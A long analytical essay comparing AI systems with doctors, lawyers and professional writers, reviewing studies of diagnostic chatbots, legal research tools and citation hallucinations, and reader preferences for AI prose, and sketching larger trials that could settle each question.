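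Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) must collect the facts itself by interviewing the patient in a text chat. Google first tested it against primary care doctors, using trained actors in simulations of the practical exams that medical students take. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was as good as the doctors' and in some respects better. These simulations covered first appointments, care over several visits, and cases with material other than text. In a separate simulation, AMIE only took the history and passed its assessment to a supervising doctor, and it did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors in the same role.

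An actor plays a case written in advance, with a known diagnosis. Real patients are less predictable. When Brodeur and colleagues took AMIE into a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess in 2025, they had to exclude two patients during the chat because the patients really wanted to discuss something other than the problem recorded for their appointment.

In the clinic study, 100 adults with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output decided on the final diagnosis from the patient's records.

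For the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis or something very close in 90% of cases. It was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% and first in 56%. Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

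AMIE and the clinicians had similar scores, even though AMIE had only a text chat to go on, while the clinicians could examine patients who came in and order tests. But some of the quality of the clinicians' diagnoses may be due to AMIE. Among those who completed a survey and had been able to read the chat, 57% thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

The same problem affects the 90% figure. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases. They may have been easier, but a clinician could also have chosen a diagnosis because AMIE had listed it.

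The patients were probably easier to interview than most. They were volunteers who spoke English and had a computer, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. More than half said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms. The study had no comparison group of patients who had a normal appointment without the chat, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

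### When a layperson supplies the facts

Members of the public who consult a chatbot on their own do much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

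When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group had 1.76 times the AI users' odds of naming one. AI users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the comparison group. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, so recognising a condition and knowing how urgent it is seem to be partly separate skills.

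Information was lost in both directions in the conversations. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. People often left things out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the drop, from 69% to under 34.5%, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were relevant, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

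A full case report is much easier to diagnose from than a patient's own account because it includes details the patient may leave out. Suppose someone's headache reached its worst within seconds, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor writing up the case would include how suddenly it started, but the patient may tell a chatbot only that they have a terrible headache and that light hurts their eyes, which also fits a migraine. Unless the chatbot asks how the headache began, it could give the wrong advice, however much medical information it has about both conditions. In the Oxford trial, two people described symptoms of such a bleed in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

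AMIE's design deals with both kinds of loss. It keeps a list of missing information, asks the patient about it, and summarises the history so that the patient can correct mistakes. Its suggestions then go to a clinician, so the patient doesn't have to choose between them alone. These features may explain much of the difference between the two studies, but the AMIE study also used a newer model and had more confident patients.

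The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current ones might do better. But one of the researchers, a general practitioner, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions used for triage suggest the same problems remain. Better models could ask better questions, but tests on simulated patients aren't enough to show that they do. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the chatbots scored higher, and those scores only weakly predicted the chatbots' results with people.

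There is also some evidence that AI can help people decide where to seek care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of a platform built for assessing symptoms. Patients who used it were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. This is compatible with the Oxford result, because a dedicated symptom checker is a different tool from a general chatbot.

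### Doctors working with AI

The first well-known trial of doctors using a model, published in October 2024, had discouraging results, even though doctors might be expected to get much more out of a model than laypeople do. It compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources such as internet search. A later trial with a similar design tested decisions about treatment and further care, known as management, rather than diagnosis. The table gives the median scores from both trials, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues report them in *Science*.

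| Written task | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis (six cases, 50 doctors) | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Management (five cases, 92 doctors) | 42% | 41% | 34% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' median score by only two points, although copying GPT-4's answers would have raised the score by about 18. In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 matched GPT-4 working alone. Cohen also reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that, in later research, structured ways of combining a doctor's work with an AI system's led to stronger decisions.

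Xing suspects that the doctors in the management trial matched GPT-4 because they unconsciously deferred to it. The scores can't confirm this, since doctors who used its advice critically might have scored just as high. A better check would be how often the doctors repeated GPT-4's mistakes, because those who deferred to it would have repeated more of them than those who used it critically.

Newer models may again outscore doctors who use AI. On the same five management cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1, later scored 89%, more than twice the score of the doctors with GPT-4. None of those doctors used o1-preview, so we don't know whether they would have matched its score if they had. All of these results come from very few cases. On the six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97%, but even its lead of about 20 points over doctors without AI could have been due to chance.

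An AI tool brought a modest benefit in real appointments at clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. About half of Penda's clinicians received the tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician writes it. It shows green if it finds no concerns, yellow if it has advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

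Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies the diagnostic error rate fell from about 35% to 29%. Some of that improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because AI Consult also warns clinicians about gaps in their records. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, employed several of the researchers.

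The study didn't find that patients recovered better when their clinicians had AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out a benefit of that size. Detecting it reliably would take answers from roughly 24,000 patients in each group, and each group had only about 20,000 visits.

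Penda's experience also suggests why doctors in the 2024 trial gained so little. An earlier version of AI Consult required clinicians to press a button for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The later version ran automatically, and its effect grew once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some errors themselves.

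### Examination, treatment and missed dangers

Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist who commented on the emergency study for the Science Media Centre, says that making diagnoses and treatment plans from written information is only a small part of most doctors' jobs. Doctors also examine patients, listen to them and comfort their families. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues accept that their study leaves out what doctors learn from looking and listening, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

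For many complaints, the lack of a physical examination may not matter much. Doctors already diagnose some patients by video or phone, and AMIE's suggestions were still fairly accurate without one. An examination matters more when the diagnosis depends on a physical sign the patient hasn't mentioned, such as a rigid abdomen. An AI system could ask a nurse to check for such signs, but none of these studies tested this.

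Treatment is a separate problem from diagnosis, because two patients with the same disease may need different things. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, a doctor who studies these decisions argues that diagnosis is only half the job, and that the other half is choosing among several reasonable options. A patient with a suspicious mass in the lung might need a biopsy immediately or another scan first, and the choice could depend on whether they tend to miss follow-up appointments. o1-preview's score of 89% on written management cases suggests that it can make such choices well when the case describes the patient's circumstances. With real patients, AMIE's plans did worse than the clinicians' on practicality and cost, which depend heavily on those circumstances.

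The most worrying errors may be omissions, because a list of diagnoses that usually includes the right disease can still leave out a fatal one. In the *Science* paper, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that doctors must not miss in a set of teaching cases. That wasn't significantly better than the doctors' results, although the model was clearly better at explaining its reasoning in writing. Its advantage may therefore be smaller where mistakes are most dangerous.

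In AMIE's clinic study, the supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, but zero stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. They added or corrected something in three chats. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of chats with additions or corrections at up to six. A patient using AMIE alone wouldn't have had this help. Doctors miss things too, and because the study had no comparison group, it can't show whether they miss more than AMIE does.

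### What a decisive trial would look like

AI systems have matched generalist doctors at listing likely diseases from written findings, which is one part of an hour spent diagnosing a patient. The evidence on history-taking is promising, but the studies that compared AI systems directly with doctors used actors as patients. The models do well at choosing treatments in written cases, but less well on practicality with real patients. No study here had an AI system direct a physical examination, and the Oxford trial gives good reason to doubt that patients could manage the whole process with only a chatbot.

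A trial could test the whole hour by randomly assigning patients with new complaints to a doctor or an AI system. The doctors would have up to an hour and could consult their usual references and colleagues. The AI system would take the history, tell a nurse what to examine, order tests and propose treatment. A doctor would watch and step in only to prevent harm, and each intervention would count as a failure of the system. Specialists who didn't know which patients had seen the AI system would later decide on the correct diagnosis, and the researchers would count missed serious illnesses, needless tests and patients who hadn't recovered.

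Such a trial would have to be large. If doctors miss a serious illness in 2% of these patients, for example, the trial would need about 2,400 patients in each group to show with reasonable confidence that the AI system's miss rate is no more than one percentage point higher. Each group would be about 25 times the size of AMIE's clinic study.

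## Whether AI legal opinions can be relied on

A legal opinion is a reasoned answer to a question of law on given facts, such as whether a tenant can end a lease early because the roof leaks. A lawyer with an hour to write one has to find the statutes and court decisions that govern the question, check that they are still good law, apply them to the client's facts and state how uncertain the answer is. An opinion can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, it may rely on a repealed statute, or cite the right cases but misread the lease.

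Most legal questions never reach a court, so nobody finds out whether the legal opinion was right, whereas doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a test or by waiting. Researchers therefore compare AI systems' legal answers with lawyers' answers, or with a reference answer that lawyers wrote. The main disputes are about whether AI systems cite real, relevant authorities and exercise sound judgement.

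### The Vals comparisons with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional work, published two comparisons of AI with lawyers in 2025. For the first, in February, US law firms supplied typical tasks and ideal answers to them. A contractor recruited "average" independent lawyers, who thought the work came from an ordinary client. A language model graded the answers against lists of required points. The table gives the lawyers' scores and the best score from the four AI tools, some of which did not attempt every task.

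| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting facts from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes on a draft contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Researching US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

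The table makes the AI tools look somewhat better than they are, because it shows only the best one for each task, but on summaries all four beat the lawyers. They were also six to 80 times faster. The lawyers did better on company filings, which took several steps of research, although only one tool attempted that task.

These tasks are parts of a lawyer's job, but none is a legal opinion. The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* of October 2025, comes closer, with 200 questions on US law that are typical of private firms' everyday work. A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research, who could use anything except generative AI. *VLAIR* compared their answers with those of ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the authorities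 cited and 10% for presentation.

The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and each AI product scored about 80%, according to LawSites (2025).

Vals also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. Those figures would give AI an average lead of at least 21 points across all the questions, but its actual lead was five to nine. The 31 points may therefore compare the lawyers with whichever product did best on each question, and a client could not know in advance which product that would be.

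For anyone relying on legal opinions, how often they are completely wrong should matter more than their average mark. Suppose one adviser scores 70% on every question, while another scores 100% on four questions out of five and zero on the fifth. The second has the higher average, but a client who can't spot the bad answers is probably safer with the first. In the Vals study, the lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products, often giving short, correct answers that left out some of the required points. Some of the AI zeros may have been harmless, though. The products failed to respond seven times for technical reasons, and in 18 other cases they returned a message that the right documents couldn't be found, which is much safer than a made-up answer.

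The lawyers led on four of the ten types of question, and one of Vals's examples shows why. The question was what remedies California provides when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them answered about real estate. But on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofits, the lawyers scored only 18%, because they left out the exceptions and cited a weak case, while the AI products scored at least 80%. A client running a trade association would have needed those exceptions, so the lawyers lost marks for more than brevity.

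Both the lawyers and the AI products had trouble checking that the law was still in force. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial help. Colorado's repeal of its requirement took effect in July 2025, when Vals collected the answers, and none of the specialist products mentioned Colorado. The lawyers scored 55% on this question. Vals's marking is lenient about outdated law. An answer that is correct and clear but cites superseded law can earn two of the three points for authorities, which gives it 87% overall. The criteria also give no separate credit for stating uncertainty, so an answer that warns that courts disagree might score no higher than a confident one.

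The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question on average, less than half the time the SRA allows for its research note. Mondaq points out that most of the questions seem to have a single direct answer and require no interpretation. The study also covers only companies willing to take part. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the largest providers, stayed out and that a third, vLex, withdrew before publication. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that the AI products of mid-2025 were at least as good as ordinary lawyers at short research questions, although their worst answers may have been worse than the lawyers'.

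### Students working with AI

Lawyers rarely use an AI system's answer without changing it, and several randomised trials have measured what people produce with AI help. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested newer tools and found larger effects in 2025. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at two US law schools did six tasks designed with practising lawyers, such as writing a client email, drafting a memo or contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, vLex's research tool. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a legal database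 and gives the results to a language model.

According to LawSites, o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved quality substantially in four of the six tasks and saved time in nearly all of them. Productivity rose in five tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) also reports that students using Vincent AI made up less than students using o1-preview or no AI. vLex sells Vincent AI, but a tool that looks up its sources would plausibly invent fewer of them.

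Schwarcz and three colleagues ran another trial with about 100 students, published in April 2026. One group used AI to combine a set of legal sources into a summary of the law, and its summaries were 50% to 70% better than the other group's. Both groups then applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used AI did better at this too, although the researchers had expected them to do worse, according to their article in The National Law Review, *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*. Better summaries seem to have made the later reasoning easier.

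Finally, everyone used AI to revise their memo. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got worse. The researchers suggest that AI can displace careful reasoning. Some of the decline could also be chance, because a memo that received a lucky high mark would tend to score lower the next time, however it was revised. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the decline was due to the AI. The trials are better evidence of what AI adds to a beginner's work than of whether an experienced lawyer could rely on an opinion that AI wrote alone.

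### Invented authorities

The best-known failure of AI legal work is the hallucinated citation, a reference to a case or statute that doesn't exist. It became notorious in 2023, when a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts a 2024 study that asked AI models about US federal cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. Specialist research tools, which some companies had advertised as free of hallucinations, did better, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study published in 2025 that still found errors in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those errors included citing real sources that didn't support the answer, so the figures aren't rates of invented cases.

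Newer general models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the share of hallucinated citations across OpenAI's GPT models. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The later GPT-6 models may do better. A model that can search a legal database should also be less likely to invent a case.

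The share of citations that are false is easy to confuse with the share of answers that contain a false citation, which can be much higher. If 2% of a model's citations are false and an opinion contains ten citations, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The measured rate of hallucinated citations also depends on which list of real authorities researchers use to check them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of a national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The share of citations that appeared to be hallucinated was 15% to 21% with the earlier version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the later one, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed. Most of the apparent hallucinations were therefore probably real authorities missing from the earlier version. Any published rate should come with an explanation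 of how the researchers decided that an authority didn't exist.

A legal opinion can mislead even when every source it cites is real. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem" and proposes checking whether each authority supports the claim made for it. A dissenting judge's opinion, a decision from another state and a binding statute don't carry the same weight. These errors are also harder to find than invented cases, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports a claim may require reading the whole judgment.

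People without legal training are likely to get the worst results. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that they often rely on popular misconceptions about the law when they describe their problems, and that a model may build its answer on the mistake. A tenant who asks how to recover a deposit "because verbal agreements don't count" might get a well-sourced answer that assumes this is true. A similar problem arose in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, where people left out the facts that mattered most.

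### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. The table combines counts from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
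| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases in the last row. The total is still growing quickly, but the rate at which Charlotin adds cases levelled off in 2026.

None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and nearly all private advice, which rarely comes before a judge.

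The count can rise sharply while the error rate falls. Suppose that people file 100,000 documents prepared with AI in one year, 2% of them contain a false citation, and courts catch a tenth of those. The database gains 200 cases. The next year people file 400,000 such documents, only 1% contain a false citation, and courts catch a quarter of those. The database gains 1,000 cases, five times as many as the year before, although the error rate has halved.

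eDiscovery Today rejects the idea that better detection explains the growth, because in that case people should also have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't rule out greater use of AI as the cause. The count also measures human carelessness, since every case in it involves someone who filed a document without checking it properly. In October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The database is good evidence that unchecked AI citations are dangerous and that many people still file them. How often current tools make them up is a separate question.

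### Precedent and sympathy

Even with perfect citations, an opinion depends on judgement about how the law applies. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o's judgement by giving it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

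GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy. The judges' rulings showed the opposite pattern. If each judge decided one version of the case, only about eight judges saw each version, so precedent may have had some influence on them that the experiment was too small to detect.

The model behaves as most people would expect from a description of a judge's job. Two defendants in the same legal position should get the same result, even if one is easier to like. Following precedent also lets people predict how a court will treat them. Sympathy is a poor guide because it can depend on a defendant's looks, accent or nationality.

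The case for the human judges is that no rule anticipates every situation. When a rule produces a cruel result, a sympathetic judge may be responding to something important that the rule leaves out, and courts have often improved the law by departing from precedents that had come to seem unjust. According to a newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the experiment's result shows either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom". The experiment can't show which, because it recorded how the judges ruled but not whether they had good reasons.

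A client who asks for a legal opinion usually wants to know what a court will do. Suppose a widow is about to lose her home under a contract that precedent clearly supports. If half the judges in her area would find a way to help her, telling her that she is certain to lose is bad advice, however well the opinion states the law. She might give up a house that she had an even chance of keeping. A model that follows precedent in its own rulings may still be able to predict that judges won't, but Posner and Saran's experiment didn't test that.

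Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, say that AI should support human judgement in the courts rather than replace judges. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for deciding what a term in a contract means.

### Advice graded by practitioners in 2026

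In the contract law study where professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time, they also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the professors' answers as likely to mislead students, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026). The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so a few people may account for much of the difference. The AI advantage was about as large on hypothetical cases, which require applying the law to facts, as on recall questions. However, these were short tutoring answers rather than advice to clients.

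The way practitioners grade may change the result. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys graded answers of three quality levels on 30 real legal tasks, both by scoring them against a rubric and by choosing the better of two. Choosing between pairs recovered the correct order of quality almost perfectly and took less than half the time, while rubric scores barely recovered it. This is a reason to be cautious about rubric-based results such as Vals's. But *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, notes that the three levels differed in every respect at once, whereas real opinions often differ in which issues they notice, and rubrics are good at catching that. Choosing the better of two opinions also doesn't show whether either is safe to use.

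The strictest test is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms. It has more than 1,200 tasks with about 75,000 criteria, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Blockchain News reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. With about 62 criteria per task, even a model that met each one 96% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 8%. Lawyers' first drafts might also fail often under this rule, so the pass rate can't be compared with the lawyers' scores in the Vals studies. It does suggest that a partner would usually need to correct something, at least with that model.

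### Testing opinions on live matters

The best test of whether AI legal opinions are reliable would use questions that clients are asking now. No published answer would exist for a model to have memorised, and the facts would be as incomplete as they usually are. For each question, a lawyer new to the matter would have an hour to write an opinion, and an AI system would write another from the same file. Without knowing who or what wrote each opinion, experienced lawyers in that field would then choose the one they would rather send to the client and say whether it was good enough to send.

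Law librarians would separately check that every authority in both opinions exists, is still in force and supports the claim made for it. They should do this after the lawyers have chosen, because the most useful result would be how often the preferred opinion relied on a bad authority. If that happened more often when the preferred opinion came from the AI system, the lawyers would be missing errors because of its fluent writing, even though they are the people most qualified to notice them. If it happened equally often, the remaining objections to relying on AI opinions would mostly be about judgement. Some of the disputes would later be settled or decided in court, which would also show whether the lawyers or the AI system had better predicted the outcome.

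## Whether AI short articles match a professional's

Ngo's list of one-hour tasks includes short articles and blog posts. Nobody can mark a whole article right or wrong, so test results depend on who judges the writing and what they look for. Ordinary readers who don't know who wrote a text tend to like AI writing about as much as human writing, or slightly more. Trained writers have mostly preferred human writing, except when researchers trained a model further on a single author's books. Journalists who check AI answers about the news find serious faults in many.

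### Half an hour of office writing in 2023

An early experiment is still useful because it timed people on short writing tasks. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work blind, much as GDPval's experts later did with other professional documents.

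People without access to ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those with access took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average writer ahead of about two thirds of the people without access.

Most of that improvement seems to have come from the model. A third of the people with access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first draft unchanged. Those who edited it usually stopped within a few minutes, and those who edited longer didn't get better grades. The graders also marked raw ChatGPT output and scored it no lower than the work of the people who had used it. So GPT-3.5 alone probably outscored the average professional on these tasks.

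The tasks suited the model, though, because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company, and nobody checked the facts. In MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy says the time savings are smaller in real work, where people have to check facts and write the prompts.

### Trained writers and general readers

The judges' training made a large difference in a later experiment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading US creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

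Then 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt and question | Trained writers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted model: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted model: better written | 27% | 57% |
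| Fine-tuned model: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model: better written | 58% | 70% |

The figures for fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios. These ratios look more extreme than the percentages because each divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. For example, a ratio of 0.13 for trained writers judging the quality of prompted models' work means that they chose AI about one time in four, whereas ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean about one time in nine.

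General readers also barely agreed with one another about the quality of prompted models' work. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. The general readers' 57% is therefore an average of very different tastes, and is little help in predicting what any one reader would choose.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that trained writers dislike. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently the program flagged an excerpt, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it. Features such as clichés explained about 16% of that effect. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

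This is good evidence that the usual AI style isn't a fixed limit of the technology, but it is weaker evidence about articles, because imitating an author favours a model trained on everything the author wrote, and a literary excerpt contains few facts that could be wrong. A newspaper could fine-tune a model on its archive and probably reproduce its house style, but the model would still need accurate information to report.

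### Blind tests of non-fiction and news

A *New York Times* quiz in March 2026 had far more judges. It showed readers five pairs of short passages. In each pair, a well-known writer wrote one passage, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own version after seeing it. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI passages.

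*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists the results for each pair, which are less favourable to AI than that total. Claude's whole lead came from the science writing, where 65% preferred its passage to one by the astronomer Carl Sagan. On the other four pairs, the human writers led by about 52% to 48% on average. Across all five pairs, people chose AI only 51% of the time, so the 54% may be the share of people who chose AI in at least three of the five.

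The science passage is the one most like a short article, but it is only a single paragraph. According to FlowingData (2026), such short passages don't need sustained coherence, and human writers would probably do better for now on longer passages or whole articles.

Readers also preferred AI explanations of claims about COVID-19. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people gave 495 ratings of paired texts. They thought the AI text was better at including the necessary information in 62% of the ratings, and more persuasive in almost as many. But a layperson may not notice when an explanation leaves out something important, so these ratings mainly measure how complete the texts seemed.

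Tests on news have mostly measured whether readers can recognise AI writing, not which version they prefer. The *Columbia Journalism Review* asked readers whether each of five news openings came from a news site or from ChatGPT. The average score across nearly 1,500 responses was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT also took the quiz and got four of the five right, mistaking a real *New York Times* opening for its own.

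*Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time* reports a company's online test in which people had to find the AI rewrite of a passage from a news story. Accuracy rose with reading time, from 55% to 75%, so a quick comparison may miss differences that a careful reader would notice. The test also didn't measure reporting, because the rewrite kept what the journalist had found out.

Readers with specialist knowledge can dislike AI text without recognising it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people with expertise in machine learning couldn't reliably tell which research abstracts involved AI. They still gave the lowest ratings to abstracts written entirely by AI, and the highest to those written by a person and then edited by AI.

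### What professional writers found wrong

The press office of the journal *Science* spent a year, starting in December 2023, comparing its published news briefs with versions by ChatGPT Plus. The briefs cover new research in 250 to 350 words, the office's senior writer Abigail Eisenstadt told the podcast Grammar Girl. Eisenstadt (2025) concludes that the model didn't meet the team's standards.

Writers scored the AI versions from 1 to 5. Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* reports average scores of 2.26 for whether they could blend in with the team's own briefs and 2.14 for whether they were compelling. Across both questions, the writers gave the lowest score 30 times and the highest score to only one brief.

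In *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, published by The Last Word on Nothing, Eisenstadt describes one of ChatGPT's worst errors. For a study that had found a correlation between children's weight and schizophrenia, it proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." It also struggled to combine two studies in one story, and wrote about only one of them.

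The test wasn't blind. Each writer compared the AI version with their own brief, and had a professional interest in finding the AI version worse. Eisenstadt argues that only someone who has read the paper will notice when a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the experiment was on mice. That is a good reason to use informed judges, but the team could have asked a second writer to read the paper and then compare unlabelled briefs. The model is also old now, and Eisenstadt had no plans to repeat the test.

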